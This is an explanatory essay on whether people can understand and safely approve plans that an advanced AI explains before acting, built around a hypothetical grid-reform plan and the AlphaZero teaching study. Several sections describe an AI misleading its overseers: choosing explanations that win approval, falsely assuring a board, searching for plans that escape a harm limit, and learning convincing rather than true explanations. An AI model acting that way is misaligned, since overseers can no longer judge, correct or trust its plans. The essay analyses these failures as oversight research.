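# Can explaining an AI's plans to human overseers fail because humans cannot understand them?

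## The proposal that an AI should explain its plan before it acts

People can oversee an AI system by watching, correcting or stopping it, or by approving its plans before it acts. In the last case, the AI describes what it plans to do and waits. People question it, and may also consult specialists or have another AI argue against the plan, before they approve or reject it. Writers on AI safety have proposed versions of this for more than a decade, mostly for systems that would plan better than any person. Programmers now routinely use a cruder version with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps and operate other software.

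The proposal is attractive because people could use an intelligence greater than their own and still make the final decision. The value of that control depends on whether they can judge what the AI proposes. Here, an *overseer* is a person or group with the authority to approve or refuse an AI's plan. A *plan* is a proposed course of action together with the predictions and reasons that led the AI to choose it. The definition includes the predictions and reasons because a bare list of actions gives an overseer almost nothing to judge.

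### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early version of the proposal in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which starts from Google Maps. The program compares many routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky could then change a setting to see another route, or take the one on the screen to "use and export or discard as I wish".

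He generalised from this to two kinds of software. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An "agent" then executes that action. A "tool" instead summarises the calculation for its user, listing the action, its probable effects along the way, and other actions that also score well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can replace the execution with a display wherever they can separate calculating from executing. He thought this separation was possible in most or all modern software, and expected it to be possible in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought an AGI would be far safer in tool mode than in agent mode.

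Karnofsky trusted the display because he thought a tool has no goal that it could advance by deceiving its user. He called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. The program might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

This assurance covers lying but not a truthful display that the user cannot follow. The Google Maps example makes the second case easy to overlook, because every driver already knows what a road, a turning and a traffic jam are.

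In an email exchange the year before (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky wrote out his design for the programmer Jaan Tallinn in a few lines of pseudocode. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes by what the user wants and keeps the best action. The last line, `report($leading_action)`, was to break that action into its component parts and display predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky added that only the prediction function would need to exceed what people and computers could already do, so he treated explaining the plan as interface design. Tallinn did not dispute that; he worried about the prediction function and how easily someone could attach a loop that acts on the reports. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute, later objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the reporting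 step is itself far from trivial.

### Plans that the user can verify

By 2016 Yudkowsky had made the user's ability to check the plan part of the problem an AI's designers must solve. He was writing about a "Task AGI", which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (Arbital was an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment) describes as a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with bounded effort. Yudkowsky, in *Safe plan identification and verification*, asked how people could give such a system examples, answers and instructions so that:

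- the AI can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- the AI can generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of those outcomes without bad side effects;
- the user can verify, through a series of further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

An AI could satisfy the first two conditions and fail the last. It might produce a harmless and effective plan for curing a disease, but its users might be unable to tell that plan from a lethal one. The designers would not yet have solved the problem by Yudkowsky's definition, which requires the user to *know* that the AI has found a safe plan.

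In a discussion below the Arbital article, Yudkowsky described how this would work. People give the AI short-term objectives, the AI describes its plans and their probable consequences, people check them, the AI acts, and people look at the results before they make more requests. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that a system that needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He thought this would be even worse if the humans needed other AI systems to help them decide, since those systems would need human decisions too.

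### "Do what I mean and check"

The researcher Seth Herd has developed the most recent of the three versions. In it, the AI infers what a person means from its knowledge of how people use language. In a comment on his post *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), Herd wrote that the AI should stop and check with the person if the consequences it predicts pass a threshold the person has set, or if it has conflicting ideas of what the person meant.

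*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) proposes that an AI should check its plans with people the way a good employee checks with a boss. When first asked for a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports the boss wants, where the information will come from and when the reports will be ready. When asked to create a European division, the employee brings the possible plans to the boss before committing any money, because each plan opens some opportunities and closes others. Herd also proposes that people instruct the AI to tell the truth, ask it how it would interpret various commands, and repeat all of this as it becomes more capable.

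"Check" has two meanings here. The employee checks the order for reports to make sure of understanding it, and the boss can correct a misreading without knowing how the reports are compiled. Checking plans for the European division requires the boss to understand the employee's plans. The analogy makes this look as easy as correcting a misread order, because bosses and employees have roughly equal intelligence. Herd does not assume that this equality lasts. He expects the method to suit a period in which AI takes months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability, with supervision becoming more high-level as the AI becomes more intelligent. But as supervision becomes more high-level, each approval covers more that the overseer has not examined.

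A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd judged the approach harder than he had thought, but also more likely to be tried. He wrote that having an AGI predict the outcomes of major requests before executing them would not be foolproof, but would help in proportion to the AGI's skill at prediction. That skill determines how much the AI knows about its plan, but not how much of that knowledge reaches the overseers.

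### Plan approval in current practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Many of them draft a plan with the agent before it writes any code. They ask why it chose two classes or a particular folder layout, and they send the plan back for revision because fixing finished code takes more work. Several then relied on the agreed plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done when they reviewed the finished work. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews show that the practice exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

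Law and official guidance also support human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and that developers now build agents to ask their users for permission. They also warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

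When an AI explains its plan before it acts, it is natural for the user to approve the plan as a whole. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The survey also calls a request for approval "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible when it asks.

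### From plan to decision

Suppose a government asks an AI to rebuild the country's electricity grid controls and the rules of its electricity market, to make power cheaper and blackouts rarer. The AI's plan has 2,000 steps across eight specialist fields: power engineering, protective equipment, control software, cybersecurity, market economics, weather forecasting, energy law and emergency planning. The energy ministry has appointed a board as overseers. The full process combines the display, questions and checks of the proposals above with expert advice and debate.

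1. **The AI forms a plan.** It searches through possible reforms, predicts their effects and settles on the 2,000 steps.
2. **The AI selects an explanation.** The board cannot absorb everything that went into the plan, so the AI chooses what to present, in what order and in how much detail.
3. **The overseers ask questions and the AI answers.** They can ask only about matters that the explanation or their own knowledge brings to mind.
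4. **Experts examine the plan.** The board sends each part to specialists in that field, who report back.
5. **AIs debate the plan.** One AI defends it and another attacks it in front of the board, in the hope that the attacker will expose what the board would have missed.
6. **The overseers decide.** They approve, refuse, or ask for more time or a smaller plan.

The plan contains one harmful interaction. A new pricing rule pays the owners of large batteries to change their output at the start of each five-minute trading period. Hundreds of steps away, the plan adjusts a safety relay, a device that disconnects a power station when the frequency of the grid changes too fast. An economist reading the pricing rule sees a cheap way to balance supply and demand, and an engineer reading the relay setting sees sensible protection for the machinery. But on a night of low demand, thousands of batteries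 respond to the same price in the same second. The frequency changes abruptly, and the relays disconnect power stations that were working normally, causing a blackout across a large part of the country.

A plan can have a fault that comes from two steps in combination, even though neither step is wrong by itself. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will approve both. To find the fault, the reader would have to check the steps in pairs, and a plan with 2,000 steps has 1,999,000 pairs.

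### Recognised and unrecognised gaps

The *understanding gap* is the difference between what overseers must understand to judge a plan and what they do understand after the AI has explained it. To judge the grid plan, overseers must understand, among other things, how the pricing rule affects the relay. A board member could learn a great deal about electricity markets and still not understand that effect.

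The size of a gap in the overseers' understanding matters less than whether they know about it. It is a *recognised gap* if they do and an *unrecognised gap* if they don't, in which case they approve the plan believing they understood it.

| State of the board | What the board believes | Likely decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood: it grasps the interaction | "We understand this plan" | Refuse, or have the AI change the pricing rule | No blackout from this cause |
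| Recognised gap: it misses the interaction | "We do not understand this plan" | Refuse, wait, ask for more, or try the plan in one region | Delay, and perhaps the loss of a good reform |
| Unrecognised gap: it misses the interaction | "We understand this plan" | Approve | The blackout reveals the gap |

A gap in understanding can do harm even when the board recognises it. The country may go without cheaper power for years, or a board under pressure may approve a plan it knows it has not understood. But the process has still partly worked, because the board knows about the gap and can look for a remedy.

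If the board does not realise that it has failed to understand part of the plan, it has no reason to ask more questions, consult another expert or run a regional trial. To outsiders, it also looks exactly like a board that has understood. It heard the explanation, asked sensible questions, received good answers and voted with confidence. It would have approved an otherwise identical plan with the pricing rule repaired, and for the same reasons, so its approval does not help anyone tell whether the plan has the flaw.

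An AI's explanation of its plan can fail even if the AI is honest. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers an AI that previews its actions and tries hard to listen and explain, but has an imperfect grasp of what people value. The future is large and complicated compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so the AI has to summarise heavily. People will notice a subtle detail that would spoil the outcome only if the AI points it out. Grace concluded that a preview helps in a middle range of cases, where the AI knows about a feature of the future and suspects that people would hate it. An AI that is wrong about people's values, and does not know where it is wrong, cannot tell which detail they need to hear.

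The grid AI could fail in this way. Suppose it predicts the disconnections but rates them by the value of the unsold electricity, which is small. It fails to account for how much people mind losing their heating on a winter night, so it lists the disconnections among several hundred minor events and leaves them out of the summary. Everything the board hears is true, but it approves the plan without hearing about the blackout.

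A better AI might warn the overseers about gaps in their understanding. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, which ranks systems by how well they model what their users want and believe, includes a level called "Do What You Know I Understood". An AI at that level models human beliefs and reports where people's expectations differ from its own. It could tell the board members that they expect the relays to stay closed on a quiet night but it expects them to open, which would alert them to a gap they had not recognised. This works only if the AI's model of their beliefs is right and they have some expectation for it to contradict. People who have never thought about relays may have none.

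In what Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", an AI is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and its users no longer watch for serious errors when they check its plans. They may be tempted to skip the check when the AI is right 99 per cent of the time (one bad plan in a hundred), although safety requires something like 99.999999 per cent (one in a hundred million). A board that has approved dozens of the AI's plans, all of them sound, cannot tell from that experience which rate applies.

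## Why some plans may be beyond human understanding

The flaw in the grid plan is easy to understand once someone points it out. Some writers expect a harder problem, in which an honest AI points out everything that matters and the overseers still cannot follow it. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI that plans better than people will sometimes choose plans whose effects people could not have worked out for themselves.
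2. For some of these plans, no explanation will give the overseers what they need to work out the effects.
3. Overseers who cannot work out all the effects of a plan cannot safely approve it.

If all three are true, there will be plans that no overseer can safely approve, however honest and patient the AI is. Much of the argument comes from Yudkowsky, who touched on it in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky and returned to it in a 2022 list of dangers from AGI. The list is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

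### Plans that people could not have made

Chess shows why a better planner will surprise people. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So a weaker player must fail to predict some of Deep Blue's moves.

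Yudkowsky applies this to plans in general in his list. He argues that a powerful AI searches through options people never consider, so they cannot check everything it examined or see all the consequences of what it proposes (item 28). He adds that a plan takes effect in the real world, which people only partly know (item 29). He also argues that a plan people could not have made depends on at least one fact they did not know, which is that this series of actions leads to the result they want (item 30).

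These are good reasons to accept that people will not find such plans themselves, but people may still be able to understand a plan when they see it. Yudkowsky's own *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* contains an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Yet anyone can check one of the program's solutions by making the moves on a cube. Christiano has argued more generally, against Yudkowsky, that checking a proposal is often easier than producing it.

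In item 30, Yudkowsky denies that this helps much, writing that an AI whose actions you can fully understand in advance "is much weaker than humans in that domain". That is false of the cube, where the program is far better than any person and its solution changes only the colours of the faces. The claim is more plausible for plans that act on an economy or a living body, where nobody can list all the effects.

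### Length, facts and concepts

Overseers may fail to understand a plan because it is too long, depends on facts they don't know, or uses concepts they don't have. Teaching helps with each of these problems, but more with some than others.

An explanation can be too long for a person to read. Yudkowsky imagined the chess program Deep Blue recommending a pawn move and a person asking it why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position that the program has scored. A club player could follow any one of these sequences, but reading a billion of them at one per second, without stopping, would take almost 32 years.

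Teaching does not help with this problem, since the reader already understands every line. More readers may help. An engineer who spent a minute on each of the grid plan's 1,999,000 pairs of steps would need about 17 working years, but a hundred engineers could finish in two months. If the flaw came from a combination of three steps, however, the same hundred engineers would need more than a century to check all 1.33 billion triples. The overseers would then have to depend on a summary, or on a program that searches the combinations for them.

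The standard example of missing facts is the air conditioner. Arbital describes someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house and thinks of bringing in cold water from the river. This person would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a better solution, because they don't know the facts that make it work. Arbital calls an agent *strongly cognitively uncontainable* if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. In item 36 of his list, Yudkowsky uses a 13th-century version of the example to argue that an AI could manipulate human minds, which people understand poorly, by methods that would seem like magic even to someone who had seen the strategy beforehand.

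The example is weaker than it looks because nobody in it explains anything. In Arbital's version, the person sees the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". A companion entry on the discussion site LessWrong, set in the 10th century, says observers would not expect the machine to work *until* someone told them how pressure relates to temperature, how electricity can drive a compressor, and so on. A good teacher could cover the main idea in an afternoon. Medieval people knew that wet skin feels cold in the wind, and an air conditioner uses the same effect. A liquid evaporates indoors and absorbs heat, then a pump compresses the vapour so that it turns back into liquid outdoors and releases the heat.

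Teaching can supply missing facts, often in hours or weeks. But an overseer who fully understands how a plan works may still not know about its worst side effect. The engineers who used chlorofluorocarbons in cooling machines from the 1930s understood how these gases cooled the air, but chemists did not realise until the 1970s that the gases damage the ozone layer.

Missing concepts take longer to supply, because a fact means nothing to a learner who lacks the concepts it depends on. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. The parents mention a seed and an egg and leave out DNA and fertilisation. They could say "DNA", but the word would mean little to a child who has no concept of a cell or of inheritance. The child will learn these concepts at school over about ten years,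 and it's hard to see how anyone could teach them in a week.

These three kinds of gap also differ in how easily people notice them. A board knows when it has read only a small part of a billion lines. The medieval householder has a recognised gap too, because he knows he cannot see from the sketch why the air would get cold. The child who is satisfied with the explanation about the seed and the egg has an unrecognised gap, as the engineers did about the ozone layer.

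### Accurate explanations and understandable ones

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will remain unable to understand some decisions of an advanced AI, whatever they are taught. His first claim, *unexplainability*, is that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. His second, *incomprehensibility*, is that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate.

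His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be useless to the applicant. A shorter explanation might include only the one or two most important facts. But the other facts also contributed, and a decision based only on those one or two might have been different.

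Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which means shortening a file without losing any information. There are 2^N sequences of N binary digits, but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every sequence and still let the reader recover the original. He reasons that an explanation must be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and that this will be impossible for some decisions.

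The counting is correct for recovering the whole original, but overseers don't need to rebuild the AI from its explanation. Suppose an applicant's income is so low that no combination of the other facts could have led to approval. "Your income is too low" is then short, true and complete enough for the applicant. If the other 98 facts could have changed the result, the same sentence is misleading. Whether a short explanation is enough therefore depends on the decision. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for decisions that come from many small contributions, none of which the explanation can safely leave out.

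Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are less convincing. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. But an AI can choose a plan without proving that it is best, and can report the calculations that led to the choice. Yampolskiy grants that his mapping may not preserve what the decisions mean. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other, and there is no known way to assign one to a concept.

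He concludes that "A non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable", but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. A chess program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation proves the move was right, and a strong player could follow it.

An AI could avoid the problem by choosing only plans it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best plans and that choosing worse ones could itself be unsafe. Yet a board might reasonably prefer a slightly less efficient electricity grid that it understands. Yudkowsky expects people to tire of taking answers on faith and to require that plans be understandable, after which "other things start going wrong". In an example he adapts from a commenter, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports, with 99.999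 per cent reliability, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient understands the report perfectly, despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Requiring that people understand a plan does not make the plan good, so the AI still needs something else that makes it choose well.

### Are there thoughts that people cannot have?

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) of the Santa Fe Institute starts from the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can understand neither our questions about physical reality nor our answers. It doesn't even have the idea of asking a question. Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality requires other tools of thought, as basic as the question, that human brains can never form.

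Wolpert has several reasons for suspecting that some things are beyond human understanding. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so evolution should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive as foragers. People can hold only about seven items in working memory. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols, and Wolpert doubts that the form people happen to use for talking to each other can also describe everything that exists. Ants that described the world in scent trails could just as easily believe that their description was complete.

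Wolpert also makes what he calls an "admittedly crude" statistical argument that since no other species on Earth can fully understand reality, ours very probably cannot either. This is weak evidence, because humans are the only species with science and mathematics, which are directly relevant to understanding reality.

Wolpert's essay also consists of finite strings of symbols, so by its own argument it may be missing something. He replies that mathematicians keep trusting their theorems even though Gödel showed that they cannot prove their system free of contradictions. The mere possibility that an unknown truth would overturn an argument is not enough reason to reject it. Similarly, an overseer could say that the mere possibility that a plan depends on something unthinkable is no reason to believe that it does.

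Like people, an AI that runs on a digital computer works with finite strings of symbols, so this limit does not put its plans beyond human understanding. The limit on memory might, because a board member cannot keep thousands of steps available at once, as a computer can. If Wolpert's deeper suspicion were true of some AI, overseers would have no way to recognise what they were missing, just as a paramecium does not know that it lacks the idea of a question.

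The physicist David Deutsch holds the opposite view. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He also thinks an AI would be a "universal explainer" in the same sense as a person, so the two could understand the same kinds of things.

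One reader quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objects that he could have carried out every basic step of a computation in kindergarten. His younger self, he writes, would "just have no idea why he'd be doing any of it" and might not have noticed if he forgot part of it. This is a good objection to relying on pencil and paper, which help people work through long computations but don't supply the concepts needed to understand them. It doesn't refute Deutsch's larger claim, since the child grew up and learned what the steps were for, though that took years.

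### Understanding before a deadline

Deutsch's claim sets no time limit on understanding. If a board member needed three years to become competent in each of the grid plan's eight fields, she could understand the whole plan after 24 years. The plan is within her reach in principle, but that doesn't help if the ministry wants her vote by the end of the year. She could ask for more time, but the AI could produce another plan while she studied.

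Yudkowsky does not claim that anything on his list is impossible in principle either. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He worries that they won't have the hundred years or a second attempt. So Deutsch could be right about what people can eventually understand, even if Yudkowsky is right that they won't understand enough in time.

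Deutsch gives overseers a reason not to treat a recognised gap in their understanding as permanent. Whether the gap will close soon enough depends on how fast people can learn from a machine that knows more than they do, which researchers have begun to measure in chess.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

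When AlphaZero considers a position, it plays out many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared a continuation it chose with others it had considered and rejected. At each step *t* they recorded the activity inside the neural network as a list of numbers, *z⁺ₜ* for the chosen continuation and *z⁻ₜ* for a rejected one. They then looked for the simplest vector *v* that was consistently more present in the chosen continuation:

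minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v · z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v · z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*.

Each such *v* was a candidate concept. To find out which candidates were useful, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the positions that illustrated each concept and tested it on others. Before training, this "student" agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of those positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

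Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the surviving concepts, in three phases. They first tried a set of chess puzzles. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, but no description in words of the concepts behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. One grandmaster improved from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. The others went from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, the four grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the first puzzles and 47 per cent of the new ones.

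One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved his bishop to a central square, a natural move by ordinary chess principles. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

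The result is good evidence that people can learn new concepts from a superhuman program. The grandmasters improved after seeing only a few examples, and Schut and colleagues suggest that they might have learned more with more time, or if they could have played moves against AlphaZero and seen its replies. But the study tested only four people and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Scores rose on only eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

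The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rest. Many candidates were probably already familiar to people or applied to just one position, so the 97.6 per cent is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people cannot understand. Still, some of the world's best players missed more than half of the final puzzles in a game whose rules they knew completely. An energy board would be learning outside its own profession and would have no answer key, whereas the researchers could mark every answer against AlphaZero's choice.

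Evidence from chess programs suggests that they share many concepts with humans and have some unfamiliar ones, which is much better for overseers than the utterly alien thoughts that Yudkowsky predicts an AI will have (item 33 of his list). McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but the deeper layers may instead discard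 information that the program no longer needs once it has nearly settled on a move.

### When a limit on the harm is enough

The remaining premise is that overseers cannot safely approve a plan unless they can work out all its effects. In item 29 of his list, Yudkowsky makes a similar leap from people's incomplete knowledge of the real world to the claim that they cannot tell whether an AI's output will have good consequences. Taken literally, this standard would rule out nearly every decision anyone makes, since nobody who approves a new railway or medicine can list all its effects.

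Overseers can judge a plan safe without knowing all its effects if they know that the total harm cannot exceed an amount they can accept. Suppose engineers know that the country's grid can survive a sudden change of 1,000 megawatts, even on a night of low demand. The board could require that no more than 500 megawatts of batteries respond to the same price in the same second. This would prevent the blackout even if nobody on the board knew about the safety relays. The board would only need to understand the limit and how to enforce it, but it would give up some of the savings expected from the full plan.

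Yudkowsky doesn't ask for certainty either. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out a decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that people cannot get even this loose a guarantee for a *pivotal act*, his term for an act powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. As a deliberately exaggerated example, he imagines an AI using tiny machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run modern AI. Limiting this plan's effects would defeat its purpose, and people could not safely try it in one region first. The argument that overseers must foresee everything is therefore much stronger for plans like this than for a grid reform that a ministry can introduce gradually.

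Whether the AI is honest also matters, because a deceptive AI could search for a plan that a limit fails to cover, while an honest AI that makes a mistake will get around the limit only by accident. In item 30, Yudkowsky points out that people could not fully foresee the actions of even a human who was as clever as they were and trying to fool them.

The limits people see on an AI's options also depend on what they understand. Arbital describes a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. A person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, so the program seems to have no way to win. But if it could use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would have an option that no analysis of the game could reveal.

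The board's limit on batteries could fail for a more ordinary reason. It might cover every battery registered with the electricity market but leave out a million electric cars whose owners have set them to charge when the price falls. The board would then have an unrecognised gap in its understanding of the limit itself, and would approve the plan in the false belief that it had capped the harm. But this gap is easier to find than the one in the original plan, because an engineer could discover it by asking what else responds to the price, without reading all 2,000 steps.

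## How an explanation can win approval without conveying the plan

The energy board judges the AI's explanation of the grid plan, not the plan itself. The AI picked that explanation from a vast number it could have written about the same 2,000 steps. Many of these would be true, yet they would leave the board believing very different things. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky made this point about the last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode. He treats an explanation as one more action that the AI selects by predicting its effect on the user. So whether the explanation reveals or hides a gap in the board's understanding depends on what the AI, or the training that shaped it, selects for.

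### Selecting for approval or for accuracy

Suppose the AI has settled on its plan and must now choose an explanation *e*. Under an *approval rule*, it picks the explanation most likely to make the board say yes:

choose *e* to maximise P(approve | *e*).

Under an *accuracy rule*, it picks the explanation that brings the board's predictions closest to its own. Let *p*(*q*) be the probability the AI gives to some event *q*, *b*(*q* | *e*) the probability the board gives to it after hearing *e*, and *w*(*q*) how much the event matters:

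choose *e* to minimise Σ *w*(*q*) · |*p*(*q*) − *b*(*q* | *e*)|, summed over all events *q*.

Suppose the AI estimates a 30 per cent chance that the pricing rule and the relays will cause a large blackout in the first year. The figures below are invented, but they show how the two rules can give different results.

| Explanation | Board's estimate of the blackout risk | Distance from the AI's 30 per cent | Chance of approval |
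|---|---|---|---|
| The savings and the main reforms, without the interaction | 1 per cent | 29 points | 90 per cent |
| All 2,000 steps in full, with nothing emphasised | 5 per cent | 25 points | 60 per cent |
| One page on how the price moves the batteries and opens the relays | 28 per cent | 2 points | 5 per cent |

Full disclosure does poorly under both rules. The approval rule selects the summary of savings, and the accuracy rule selects the single page if the blackout is the event that matters.

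An AI can follow the approval rule without lying or wanting to deceive, and without anyone having written the rule down. Developers select for approval when they reward an AI for answers that people accept. A ministry does the same when it keeps buying from whichever company's AI gets the board to approve the most plans.

The two rules are also hard to tell apart from outside. If the AI repaired the pricing rule, its own estimate of the blackout risk might fall to 1 per cent. The summary of savings would then be both the most persuasive and the most accurate explanation.

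The accuracy rule also has a weakness, because it depends on how the forecasts are weighted. Suppose the AI makes several hundred forecasts about the plan and counts them all equally. Replacing the summary of savings with the page on the relays brings the board's forecast of a blackout 27 points closer to the AI's. But the AI could gain 30 points by bringing the board one point closer on each of thirty trivial matters, which might be easier to explain. The AI can avoid this only if it knows which events matter most to people. The rule also passes on the AI's mistakes, since it brings the board's forecasts closer to the AI's whether or not the AI is right.

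### When the objective includes the listener

Yudkowsky wanted designers to write such rules out because he thought the English phrase "describe the consequences to the user" concealed the danger. He wrote that the instruction, translated from the mathematics, is to "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality", which a program can do in ways nobody intended. He gave the example, from the LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur, of the patient who kills himself after an accurate prognosis. This can happen when an AI is scored on how accurately the user predicts the outcome and not on how good the outcome is.

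An AI that chose the grid plan and its explanation together, and scored itself on how accurately the board predicted the outcome, might favour whichever plan is easiest to predict. For example, it could propose cutting power to each district for two hours every evening on a printed timetable, which would let the board predict every outage.

Yudkowsky pointed out that scoring only the outcome might instead lead the AI to tell the user something false, because acting on the falsehood leads to what the AI counts as a good result. A grid AI that puts little value on warm homes could falsely assure the board that the relays will stay closed. Scoring the user's happiness would be worse, since the AI would raise its score by persuading people to take drugs.

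Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. Designers can prevent some of them by having the AI finalize its plan before it chooses an explanation, so that it cannot make the plan worse just to make it clearer. This would prevent the failure in the timetable example but not the harm to the patient, which comes from the explanation itself.

In the same debate, the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different difficulty. He argued that summarising a plan can itself take a great deal of intelligence. Google Maps can summarise a route by its distance and driving time, but a more general planner would have to turn its raw calculations into a description people can read, perhaps of a world very unlike ours. Karnofsky's tool displays other plans next to the one it recommends, but the summariser presumably would not display other summaries or explain how it produced the one it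 gave. The board would be relying on a second powerful system that nobody had checked. A third AI could check the second, but someone would then have to check the third.

The chain of checkers has to end in something people can test for themselves. Developers could ask the summariser many questions they already know the answers to, reward it for correct answers, and hope that it stays truthful on the questions they cannot test.

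### Knowledge that people cannot check

Christiano has explained why this hope may fail. He uses *inaccessible information* to mean, roughly, anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn from it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the idea with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there record the planets' positions over a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately many days ahead. They can easily check the predictions, but they cannot see whatever the network has learned about why the planets move, so they are no closer to a theory of gravity.

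Overseers could train the network to explain itself, but they would have to decide which explanations to reward. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives an example in which a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today. The model bases this on the fact that Bob refuses every third day, and today is one of those days. A person judging the model's explanations would probably prefer the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold. If the judge cannot check which explanation is true, the judge will reward the false one.

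Training might favour convincing explanations over true ones, even when the true ones sound just as good. A model that already predicts people well can produce a convincing explanation by predicting what its trainer would most readily believe. To give a true explanation, it needs extra machinery to translate its internal state into human terms. If training favours simple solutions, the model may learn to give the convincing explanation because that takes less machinery.

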